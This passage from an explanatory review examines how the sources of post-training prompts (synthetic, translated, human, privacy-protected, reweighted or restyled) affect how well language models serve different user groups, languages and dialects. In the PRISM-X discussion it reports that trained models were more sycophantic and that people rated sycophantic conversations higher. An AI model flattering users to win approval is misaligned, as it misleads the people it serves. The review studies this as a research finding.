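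None of this shows who benefits. A representative set of 80 questions would contain only about one from a group that makes 1% of all requests. The researchers also removed conversations flagged as toxic before they began, so requests from people who ask about sex or abuse for ordinary reasons may have been missing from both sides of the comparison.

In the study's Japanese experiment, the researchers translated the English prompts into Japanese, had models answer them and trained five base models on the results. Four of the five beat their official versions on a Japanese edition of MT-Bench. But this training barely improved Llama's scores on academic tests of Japanese. A version of Llama with further pretraining on Japanese text did clearly better on questions about Japanese history, finance and manners. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to follow instructions from translated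 prompts but needs pretraining to learn about a culture. However, prompts from Japanese users might have taught the model more, since few people typing English into LMSYS's site would have asked about Japanese manners.

Mora and colleagues came closer to testing that. They translated real English prompts into 12 languages spoken in Europe, including Welsh, Basque and Latvian. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote them, first to sound more natural and then to suit the local culture, and answered every version. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on each version gave these results:

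| Training prompts | Knowledge test (Global-MMLU) | Maths test (MGSM) | Win rate against the "translated" model, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | 56.2% | – |
| More natural | 53.1% | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Culturally adapted | 57.9% | 66.0% | 66.1% |

Changing only the prompts clearly changed the trained model. It is harder to tell whether the new prompts worked by suiting local people better, because cultural adaptation also raised the maths score by about ten points. Local customs can't matter much in a maths test, so something else about the rewritten prompts must have helped too. The requests also hadn't been sent by Welsh or Basque speakers.

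### What the same money buys

Synthetic data looks much better against human data when the two are compared at equal cost instead of with equal numbers of examples. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one for the same kind of conversation costs about one cent. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

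The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had another model judge their responses. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but never on summarising.

The study is a fair test of which dataset to buy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of prompts because the prompts, responses and preference labels all came from different sources. It also has no scores by user group. In one result relevant to representation, training on the same kind of prompts as the test didn't guarantee a better score. Models trained on Anthropic's own human data did worse on helpfulness than models trained on HelpSteer3, another human collection, even though the test prompts came from Anthropic's early dataset.

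Average scores can also stay about the same when all the training data is replaced. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes training one version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 examples extracted from a model and another on the original dataset. The two versions performed about equally well on all but one of the benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover subjects such as maths and general knowledge, so a loss confined to a small group of users would probably not show up in the scores.

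### Training on one group and testing on another

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how well a model trained on some people's prompts answers other people's. They divided the English part of WildChat in three ways:

- by time, into 12 periods of equal size
- by user group, according to how early people first appeared in the log and how many prompts a day they sent
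- by place, using nine cities, states and regions, such as California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo

Each test compared a matched model, trained on prompts from the same part of the log as the test questions, with a mismatched model, trained on prompts from a different part. GPT-4o judged their answers to 100 questions. Training three base models on each of 27 mismatched training sets produced 81 mismatched models, which were tested in 192 settings.

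| How the prompts differ | MAUVE (1 = indistinguishable) | Mismatched model loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Seegmiller and Preum conclude that the ability to follow instructions doesn't transfer between these groups of users. If they are right, missing prompts are a serious problem, because a model trained on prompts from the wrong group would almost always give the worse answer.

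### Why the 88% figure is hard to accept

The loss rates don't follow how much the prompts differ. Measured by MAUVE, prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different time periods, yet the mismatched model lost twice as often across user groups. Prompts from California and Tokyo had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time periods, and the loss rate for that pair was 77%.

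The time results also understate the effect of the mismatch, because the two models shared much of their training data. In one setting, the mismatched model was trained on periods 0 to 2 and the matched model on periods 0 to 5, so about half of the matched model's examples would have come from the same periods as the mismatched model's. The comparisons across user groups and places had no such overlap, so the 44% and the 88% aren't comparable.

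Leaving out ties, the mismatched model lost about 98% of the comparisons between user groups, even though both models started from the same base model and learned from responses by OpenAI's chatbots. Differences in the quality of those responses probably don't explain the result. Early and late users may have talked to different versions of ChatGPT, and the better version's responses would have trained a better model. But Seegmiller and Preum tested each pair of groups in both directions, and mismatched models almost never won, whereas a model with better training responses should have won many of its tests even when its prompts were mismatched.

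Heavy users may better explain the matched model's advantage. The researchers kept test prompts out of its training data, but apparently not other prompts by the same people. Someone who sends hundreds of prompts from one template would then appear in both sets. One such template asks for a very short reply to a message and forbids any introduction, and a matched model could learn that user's format. The published examples by place also look like templates. Both Pennsylvania prompts begin "write a script about" and concern college sports, while the Massachusetts ones ask for "vividly detailed" stories. A few prolific writers could also explain why MAUVE was so low between places, five of which are US states. If so, the matched model's advantage was with particular people, and a new user from Pennsylvania might not benefit.

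Language may also play a part. One of the representative prompts from Paris is "explique de manière claire pour ma documentation ma pipeline", even though the researchers had restricted the data to English. One example can't show how common French prompts were, but a model trained partly on them would have an advantage with French questions.

One judge model gave all the verdicts, and the researchers don't report randomising the order of the two answers. If the model tended to pick the first answer, some verdicts would be wrong, mostly where the answers were close in quality, as they seem to have been in the time settings.

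Training two models on random samples of the log would be a simple control that would settle much of this. Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE between such samples but never trained models on them. The two models should each win about half of the comparisons that aren't ties. If the one labeled "matched" won nearly all of them, the evaluation would be at fault.

Even a corrected result would be only indirect evidence about synthetic prompts, because people wrote the prompts on both sides of the comparison. The user groups also don't indicate age, gender or education. The study is best read as a reason to test differences between users more carefully.

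### What people prefer after training on their own data

The person using a model is a better judge of whether it serves them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 participants from PRISM, a survey that had recorded people's ratings of AI responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which.

| Model | Chosen as best after one response | Rating compared with the ordinary model (100-point scale) |
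|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on PRISM participants' pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Same data, plus an adjustment learned for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Ordinary Llama with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants liked the models trained on their data, and most of the benefit came from combining everyone's data. Adjusting the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. Kirk and colleagues had expected that combining data from people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for individuals, but they found little sign of this. The benefit also held in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original study hadn't asked people to discuss.

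The experiment doesn't show that people need their own data in the pool. Every participant had contributed data to it, and the experiment included no model trained with one group's data left out. Someone who had never taken part might have liked the pooled model just as much.

People's preference for a model also doesn't prove that it served them better. The two trained models wrote longer responses, and each extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage, though the personalised model kept a significant one. The trained models were also more sycophantic, and people gave higher ratings to sycophantic conversations.

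Two other studies varied whose opinions or feedback a model learned from. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), models tuned on women's feedback produced slightly less toxic text than models tuned on men's, but the two didn't differ in emotional awareness. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares models tuned to match the opinions of 13 demographic groups. Even with equal budgets, some groups gained more than others. A group with a coverage ratio of 1 could therefore benefit less than its share of the data suggests.

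Kirk and colleagues also repeated their experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using the person's demographics and own description of their values, and held its own conversations with the four models. Its rankings put the models in the same overall order as people's did. For individuals they were little better than guessing:

| Agreement with a participant's top choice | Share of trials |
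|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

A developer who relied on the simulation would have picked the right model for the average participant but learned little about who preferred a different one. The simulated users also favored the model listed first, ranking it best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last best in only 7.2%, while people showed a slight preference for the last position. Some subjects, including abortion and British immigration, came up almost only in people's conversations. The simulation could miss harm to a left-out group on such subjects, because simulated members of that group may never raise them.

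### Dialects, second-language English and small languages

Models serve some people worse than others, but it is harder to show that missing prompts are a cause, because pretraining data has many of the same gaps.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency. The translations varied in five features of writing, including vocabulary, organisation and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then collected responses from 34 open models to the same 5,000 prompts. Each step up a four-step fluency scale was associated with responses scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale, depending on the feature. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

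Some of that gap may exist because the requests were vaguer. Content, which measures how fully a prompt develops its ideas, was one of the features with the largest effect, and any reader would struggle to answer an underdeveloped request. The imperfect English was also synthetic, and real learners make different mistakes and may leave out different things.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tests whether rewording a question in another dialect changes a model's answer. Among MMLU exam questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when the wording changed to Singaporean or African American English. Counting only these questions exaggerates the drop, since some of the correct answers were lucky guesses that any rewording might undo. But average accuracy across all questions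 also fell.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, came closest to testing whether the missing prompts make models worse. Their software found dialect features in only 0.81% of the preference prompts for OLMo 2 7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3. The true shares may be lower, because the software produces false alarms on users' messages. The researchers then retrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with extra preference pairs in which the better response matched the user's African American or Singaporean English. Control models received the same number of extra pairs in standard English.

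| Added pairs | Share of all pairs | Did the model match users' dialect more than the control did? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | No |
| 5,000 | – | No |
| 20,000 | 14% | No |
| 60,000 | 33% | Yes, by very different amounts in four runs |

These results cover dialect features that weren't in the added pairs, so they test whether the model learned a general habit. It did so only when the added pairs made up a third of the training data, and it then also used dialect when responding to people who had written in standard English. Giving a small group its proportional share of prompts would probably not have changed this behaviour.

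The group's absence from post-training wasn't the only cause, because the larger OLMo model rarely reproduced a user's African American English even before post-training. Kou and colleagues leave it to the dialect's speakers to decide whether it should. Someone may want a chatbot to understand their dialect without imitating it, and the experiment didn't test understanding.

The evidence for small languages is somewhat more encouraging. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares ways of training a model in Basque. Synthetic instructions in both Basque and English gave the most reliable results, but English instructions alone were still competitive as long as the model also trained on ordinary Basque text.

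English training examples transferred less well to other languages in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025). With the same amount of compute, OLMo 3 7B scored 16.5% higher on average on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, when trained on examples translated into the target language than when trained on English ones. The gain was 5.2% on problems from AIME, a maths competition, and 1.2% on a broader knowledge test. Both studies compare languages, so neither shows whether Basque speakers would do better with prompts that Basque speakers had written.

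Exam scores may miss what speakers care about, but speakers may disagree when asked to judge examples. The synthetic instructions in *LuxIT* (2025), built from Luxembourgish texts, improved models' results on language exams and classification tasks. When native speakers rated 100 of the examples, they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

### The case that broad skills transfer

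These studies fit a fairly optimistic view that most skills carry over from other people's prompts. In the Japanese experiment, writing, role-play and science needed no local prompts, and PRISM-X participants liked the pooled model almost as much as the personalised one.

Where a model does need examples of how a group writes, synthetic ones may be enough. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic conversations in English dialects. Its accuracy at choosing a suitable response reached 47% with roughly 4,400 examples (1.2% of the training pool) and 93% with roughly 36,500 (10%). The test conversations came from the same generator, so the model might do worse with real speakers. A small group might struggle to supply that many examples, but a developer can generate them.

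Missing prompts should also harm larger models less. A larger model has usually learned more in pretraining, including more about minor languages and places, so it has less left to learn in post-training. Most of the models trained for these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, far below the leading commercial systems, so the harm in those systems could be smaller than the studies suggest.

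There is little evidence that larger models close the gap between groups. In the study of English fluency, larger models gave better responses overall, but less fluent writers could still be just as far behind. Seegmiller and Preum's 14-billion-parameter model lost as often as the 7-billion one, though those loss rates are doubtful for other reasons. Size is also unlikely to help when groups disagree about what a good answer is. A more capable model may learn the majority's answer more reliably, but it still needs evidence that someone else wants a different one.

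### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would train several copies of one base model, changing only the prompts. Each training set would have the same number of prompts, and one model would write all the responses.

| Training prompts | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Human | The standard for the others |
| Synthetic, made in the usual way | The total effect of replacing people's prompts |
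| Synthetic, with each group's human prompts as seeds for its original share | Whether restoring a group's share is enough |
| Human, with one group's prompts replaced by other people's | Whether that group needs its own prompts |
| A second random sample of human prompts | How much results vary by chance |

The test questions should come from people who contributed nothing to the training sets. Otherwise the researchers could mistake a heavy user's habits for a difference between groups, as may have happened in the WildChat study. Each person would see two answers to one of their own requests, in random order, and choose the more useful one. The researchers would also record the answers' length and flattery, since both can affect which answer people choose.

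Write $h_g$ for the share of group $g$'s choices that go to the model trained on human prompts, counting a tie as half. If $h_g$ is 0.5, the group has no preference. The extra harm to the group from synthetic prompts is

$$D_g=h_g-h_{\text{others}}$$

Suppose the human-prompt model wins 58% of choices in every group. Synthetic prompts are then equally worse for every group, and $D_g$ is 0. If the human-prompt model wins 65% among Tamil speakers and 52% among everyone else, $D_g$ for Tamil speakers is 13 percentage points. Comparing $D_g$ with each group's coverage ratio would show whether model quality fell most for the groups that lost the most prompts.

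The main expense would be recruiting participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, researchers would need about 390 independent choices from each. A 5-point difference would take about 1,570. Several choices by one person provide less information than the same number from different people, so the number of choices needed would be higher in practice. Kirk and colleagues' experiment had 530 people and about 2,100 trials, which would be enough to compare a few large groups but not a dozen small ones.

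Training would require few resources by comparison. Seegmiller and Preum's runs each took about two hours on a single graphics processor. Some of the prompts already exist, because the 1,252 people in the four-country study donated their ChatGPT histories along with their age and gender. With their consent, researchers could train models on some of the histories and ask the remaining donors to judge the answers to their own past requests.

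## Privacy-protected synthetic copies of real prompts

A company with a large log of real requests already has much of the variety that generators tend to lose, but using the log can expose people's private information. Contractors may read the prompts to write or judge responses, and the trained model may memorise private details and repeat them to strangers. To avoid both risks, a developer can train a generator on the real prompts, with a mathematical limit on how much any one prompt can affect the generator, and then use only the prompts it writes.

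Deleting names and addresses from real prompts doesn't fully protect privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) examined about 12,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena Conversations, whose publishers had already tried to remove personal information. GPT-3.5 flagged more than 6,000 possibly sensitive details, such as names, employers and dates. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that 21% to 41% of the flagged details were sensitive, depending on the type.

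### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the output of a computation. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra prompt. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

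Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how many times more likely an outcome can become when someone's prompt is added or removed. At $\varepsilon=0$ the prompt makes no difference, at 3 the limit is a factor of about 20, and at 6 it is about 400. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance on top of that limit. Yu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0000005.

Suppose the synthetic prompts have a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning a particular clinic if your prompt isn't in the data. With $\varepsilon$ at about 6, adding your prompt could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 2,500. This guarantee is weak, but it covers the worst case, and actual leakage is usually much smaller. When the researchers planted fake phone numbers and addresses in the training data, an ordinary generator reproduced those that appeared 10 or 100 times, while the private generators reproduced none.

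The guarantee covers each prompt separately, so a person's epsilon grows in proportion to the number of prompts they sent. For someone who sent ten prompts about the same illness, epsilon would be about 60, which is too high to protect them meaningfully.

### Yu and colleagues' method

The researchers started with 180,000 opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log from a model-comparison site.

1. They trained LLaMA 13B to write similar prompts. At each training step, software capped the influence of each prompt, which is called clipping, and added random noise to the total.
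2. They sampled a million synthetic prompts from this generator.
3. Software grouped the synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning.
4. Each real prompt counted as one vote for the nearest cluster.
5. The researchers added random noise to each cluster's count, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.
6. They sampled synthetic prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

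If $h_c$ is the number of real prompts nearest cluster $c$, $z_c$ is the noise, $N$ is the number of real prompts and $T$ is the number of synthetic prompts wanted, the cluster supplies

$$n_c=\max\!\left(\left\lceil T\,\frac{h_c+z_c}{N}\right\rceil,\,0\right)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A cluster whose noisy count is zero or negative supplies nothing.

Training the generator used $\varepsilon = 5.94$ of the privacy budget, and the counts raised the total to 5.98. Annotators can read the synthetic prompts and developers can train on them without weakening the guarantee, because further processing of a private output reveals nothing more about the original data.

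To test the result, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each set of prompts and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on each set of answers. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to 800 real prompts with those of a model trained on FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks.

| Training prompts | MAUVE against real prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 68.9% |
| Private synthetic, $\varepsilon\approx6$, resampled | 0.975 | 67.8% |
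| Private synthetic, $\varepsilon\approx6$, not resampled | 0.912 | 62.7% |
| Private synthetic, $\varepsilon\approx3$, resampled | 0.967 | 65.6% |
| FLAN | 0.124 | 50% (the baseline) |

Resampling was bound to improve MAUVE, the similarity score, because both compare cluster counts and both used the same family of software to represent meaning. The win rate is better evidence, and on that measure resampling closed most of the gap to real prompts. The private synthetic prompts also beat private training on the real prompts and their answers, which scored 60.7%. The researchers suggest that protecting the much longer answers as well lowered the model's quality.

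Both measures are averages, so a small group could lose all its requests without much effect on either.

### What the noise does to rare requests

With 180,000 real prompts and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster receives 180 votes. The table shows what happens to clusters of different sizes when the developer wants 180,000 synthetic prompts. These figures are calculated from the published algorithm, and Yu and colleagues don't report them.

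| Real prompts nearest the cluster | Chance of supplying nothing | Average supplied | Middle 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Practically zero | 180.5 | 161–200 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 20.6 | 1–40 |
| 9 | 18% | 10.4 | 0–29 |
| 0 | 50% | 4.2 | 0–20 |

The noise barely changes an average cluster, but a cluster of 9 has about an 18% chance of disappearing. It disappears if the noise is −9 or lower, which is at least 0.9 standard deviations below zero.

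On average, though, small clusters gain slightly. Negative counts are raised to zero, but counts that are too high are not lowered, so a cluster of 9 supplies about 10 prompts on average. If a thousand small groups each had a cluster of 9, together they would have slightly more than their share of the prompts, but about 184 groups would have none. A developer who reported only the combined coverage ratio of small groups would miss the groups with no prompts.

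The losses from counting can be reduced with little effect on privacy. Halving the noise would cut the chance of losing a cluster of 9 to under 4%. The privacy loss from the counts would roughly quadruple, but from only 0.04, so the total $\varepsilon$ would rise to about 6.1.

### Requests lost before the counting

Much larger losses happen earlier, when the conversations are filtered. Yu and colleagues kept only those in English, which reduced the million conversations to about 780,000. People who wrote in other languages therefore have a coverage ratio of roughly zero, whatever the privacy settings. The researchers chose English because it accounted for about 80% of the prompts, but a company could keep the other languages. Yu and colleagues also removed duplicates, two heavily repeated templates, and conversations that contained redacted names or had been flagged by OpenAI's moderation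 tool, which left about 200,000.

The generator still produced some text in other languages. The cluster with the fewest votes included samples in Thai and Chinese. Real prompts in those languages couldn't vote for it because the language filter had already removed them.

The second loss occurs because the clusters come from the synthetic prompts. If the generator never writes about appealing against a refused visa, visa appeals have no cluster. Real prompts about them count towards the nearest cluster, perhaps travel planning, so resampling would add more requests for itineraries. Even removing all the noise from the counts wouldn't help, because resampling can only select prompts that the generator has written.

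Long prompts tend to have more influence on each training step, so clipping reduces their influence more than that of short prompts. When Yu and colleagues clipped more tightly, the generator wrote shorter prompts. People who paste in a whole contract or medical letter could therefore be underrepresented in the synthetic prompts, even if their subject is common.

### Methods since 2024

Researchers have since tried other ways to make privacy-protected copies. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, a 2025 paper, sorts the methods into three groups. The first trains a generator privately, as Yu and colleagues did. The second uses private examples to select from text written by a public model. The third privately combines a model's predictions as it generates text.

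The best-known selection method is Private Evolution, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends to avoid private training. A public model writes candidates, each private example counts as a vote for the candidates nearest to it, and the model writes variations on the winners for the next round. The private text never enters the model. But Chien and Hu (2026) explain in *MAPLE* that the method struggles when the private data is unlike what the model tends to write. They extract a private table of the data's characteristics and use it to guide the first candidates. For prompts, such a table might record language and subject, which could help cover needs that the model wouldn't otherwise write about.

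The approach is also spreading to other parts of post-training. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies it to the comparisons between responses used in preference training.

The most discouraging recent result comes from *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether synthetic text carries over new facts, using about 200,000 records about invented creatures. Each tested fact appeared in about 200 records, so it was not private to one person.

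| Synthetic text from a 4-billion-parameter generator | MAUVE | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.83 | 92.5% |
| Private, $\varepsilon=10$ | 0.73 | 3.86% |

The private synthetic text resembled the original but kept almost none of its facts. On a set of news articles, training on the synthetic text began to beat no training only when a fact appeared in about 600 articles. Private Evolution also failed, because selecting from a generator's outputs can't recover facts the generator never produces.

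Prompts may lose less, because a generator can write a question about visa appeals using what it learned in pretraining. It would have more trouble with a benefit introduced last month or a local name for a form. People whose requests depend on such details could keep their share of the prompts, but those prompts could lack the details that made them useful.

### Systems that exclude rare requests on purpose

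Some systems leave out rare requests as a privacy feature. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (Apple, 2025) describes how Apple learns which prompts people use to create custom emoji. Devices whose owners have opted in report whether a particular prompt fragment has appeared on them, but sometimes send a random answer instead. Apple sets the level of this random noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before it becomes visible, and promises that "unique or rare prompts aren't discovered".

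For longer text, Apple has devices vote for the synthetic emails most similar to their owners' recent ones. The original emails never leave the device. This protects users more than the method of Yu and colleagues, who assume that the company already holds everyone's prompts.

The method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original text on people's devices. It groups similar texts, discards groups below a minimum size, and generates new text from the noisy average of each remaining group. The researchers also require the output to be unlikely to resemble any rare text. They argue that differential privacy alone doesn't ensure this, and that people may object if a synthetic text comes close to something unusual they wrote.

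That requirement conflicts with representation. If only nine people ask how to register a birth in a particular refugee camp, a system that meets the requirement should produce nothing similar. The basic version of the algorithm also produces one text per surviving group, regardless of the group's size, so a developer would have to use the group counts to restore the original proportions.

### Unequal effects of privacy

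A private procedure must behave almost the same whether or not one person's prompt is in the log, so it can't reliably preserve a request that only one person makes. Whether it preserves the requests of a group of several hundred depends on the method and the size of the log.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that private training can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. In one test, a private model classified gender much less accurately for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was wider than in the non-private model. They attribute this to clipping and noise. Examples from small groups often have more influence on each training step, because the model hasn't learned them yet, so clipping reduces their influence more.

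The harm may not be inevitable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study in which it didn't necessarily appear when researchers chose training settings specifically for private training. Yu and colleagues tuned their settings, but for the best MAUVE score, which barely reflects small groups. Testing settings on private data also uses some of the privacy budget.

In experiments on tables of personal data, *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) found that one private synthetic data generator narrowed the gap in size between large and small groups, while another widened it. Auditors therefore have to test the particular method a developer uses.

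Unusual records may also receive less protection in practice. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an attacker could tell whether a record had been used to make a synthetic dataset. Privacy noise greatly reduced the attacker's success overall, but it protected unusual records less than randomly chosen ones. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining risk. No characteristic of the records predicted which ones these would be, so a developer couldn't remove the riskiest prompts in advance.

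### What might protect small groups

The remedy with the fewest drawbacks is a larger log. With 1.8 million prompts instead of 180,000, a cluster of 9 would grow to about 90 while the noise stayed the same size, so the chance of losing the cluster would be negligible. An open project with a small log could not preserve fairly rare requests this way. A company with hundreds of millions of users could, but it would have to collect or keep more of people's private messages.

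Pooling small clusters is another option. Twenty clusters of 9 would together have 180 votes, so the noise would hardly affect them. But the method would then draw from the pool without regard to which of the twenty needs each prompt expresses, and most of the selected prompts would express the needs that the generator writes about most. Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Adding clusters improved the MAUVE score at first, but beyond a certain point the score levelled off or fell.

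A developer could also give small groups a larger privacy budget, which means adding less noise to their counts. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, a cluster of 9 would almost never disappear. But the prompts of the people this was meant to help would have the weakest privacy guarantee. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the 2025 differential privacy guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, said that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. The developer would also have to decide which clusters count as small without looking at the exact counts, because a choice based on them could reveal who is in the data.

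*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a minimum clipping threshold for private training. This improved accuracy for the worst-served class in classification tests, so the effect on a prompt generator is unknown.

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a separate private generator for each group. If every record belongs to only one group, each generator can use almost the whole privacy budget, because each record affects only one generator. The method samples from each generator in proportion to a noisy count of the group's size. Training separately keeps a large group's patterns from overwhelming a small group's, but it gives each generator less data to learn from. The researchers work with tables rather than text, and expect the method to help in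 some cases and do harm in others.

A log of prompts would be easiest to divide by language, since software can usually detect it and few logs record age or gender. But languages with few prompts would be severely short of data. Yu and colleagues trained their generator on batches of 4,096 prompts, so a language with 1,800 prompts couldn't fill one batch. If a language had a hundredth of the data and the developer kept the same privacy settings, the noise in each training step would be about a hundred times larger relative to the prompts' contribution.

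## Reweighting, restyling and collecting new prompts

A private copy of a log can at best preserve the requests people put in it. If a group sent few requests, a developer can give that group's prompts more weight, have a model rewrite prompts in other styles and languages, or ask people for new ones. Reweighting needs no new human input, while collecting new prompts needs the most.

### Giving existing prompts more weight

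Reweighting multiplies each prompt's effect on training. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use the standard weight for a group $g$:

$$w_g=\frac{\text{target share of group } g}{\text{observed share of group } g}$$

Suppose a training set has 980 prompts from group A and 20 from group B, and the developer wants an 80/20 split. Each prompt from A gets a weight of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, and each prompt from B gets 0.20/0.02, or 10. A prompt from B counts about 12 times as much as one from A.

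The cost of uneven weights is that results depend heavily on a few prompts. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{980\times0.816^2+20\times10^2}\approx377$$

An average over the weighted set is about as uncertain as one over 377 equally weighted prompts. Group B's 20 prompts carry a fifth of the total weight and come from at most 20 people. If one person sent five of them, that person's requests make up 5% of the weighted training data.

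Collecting a few new prompts helps more than applying a large weight. In the table, the 980 prompts from A and the 20% target for B stay fixed, and only the number of prompts from B changes.

| Prompts from B | Weight of each | Share of the total per prompt | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | – | – |
| 20 | 10 | 1% | 377 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 0.4% | 688 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.2% | 950 |
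| 245 | 1 | 0.08% | 1,225 |

Adding 30 prompts from B makes the whole set only 3% larger but raises the effective sample size by more than 80%. A developer who can't get them could settle for a target share of 10% for B, which gives an effective size of 754. If the set has no prompts from B, the formula divides by zero, and no weight can restore the group.

Effective sample size comes from the theory of estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to training. But experiments with predictive models support the same conclusion. Rolf and colleagues found that giving extra weight to a badly underrepresented group could help it, though less than a better mix of training data would have.

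Developers can also increase a group's weight by repeating its examples. Of the 74,865 training examples for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), only 57,682 are unique, because the developers used most of the Cantonese examples twice. Training made three passes through the set, so the model saw each repeated example six times. Group B would need about 12 copies of each prompt, and the model would see each prompt about 37 times in three passes. It might then memorise the 20 requests and learn little about similar ones.

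Weights may also have less effect than the formula suggests. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influenced neural networks early in training, but that this effect faded over later passes through the data if the network could fit all its training examples. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the amount restored depends on settings unrelated to the weights. The experiments used classifiers, and post-training often makes only a few passes, so the fading may matter less for chat models.

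Reweighting can even harm the group it is meant to help. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated medical predictions using a different formula, which weights people by group and outcome together so that the two appear unrelated. When a minority group really did have more cases of an illness, the share of that group's cases the model missed rose by 6 percentage points after reweighting, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group, while overall accuracy barely changed. A developer who reweights prompts should therefore test the model on each group separately.

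The same technique can be applied to invented people, but the benefits are less certain. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), giving underrepresented personas more weight raised the share of topics with no counterpart in the comparison conversations from 43.8% to 53.3%, but didn't make the conversation broader overall. A model generated the new topics, so they may reflect what it associates with those groups more than what the groups would raise.

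Finally, a developer can reweight only by characteristics that someone has recorded. WildChat includes language and approximate location, so a developer can give more weight to prompts in Spanish, but not to prompts from pensioners.

### How PersonaFactory restyles prompts

Restyling changes how a prompt is written while trying to keep what it asks for. The largest recent example is PersonaFactory, which Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, used to produce about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. Real WildChat conversations supplied 58% of the seeds, and the synthetic sets UltraChat and Nemotron supplied the rest. The process has five steps:

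1. Three models wrote 743,010 personas. Each has a background, such as age, occupation and region, and a writing style, covering things like capital letters, typing errors and switching between languages.
2. Software matched each conversation to a persona. In one mode the persona had to write the prompt's language. In the other, software picked any persona at random, and a model first translated the prompt into that persona's language.
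3. A model rewrote the user's messages in the persona's style. Software protected code, numbers and quotations from changes.
4. A model wrote new responses to the restyled messages. Another checked that the user's next message would still make sense after each response.
5. A final check looked for problems such as the wrong language or an invented personal experience. About 79% of the conversations passed.

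The researchers chose occupations independently of region because early versions had made too many Swiss personas watchmakers or software engineers. This removes one stereotype, but it also keeps the personas' jobs from matching each country's real labour market.

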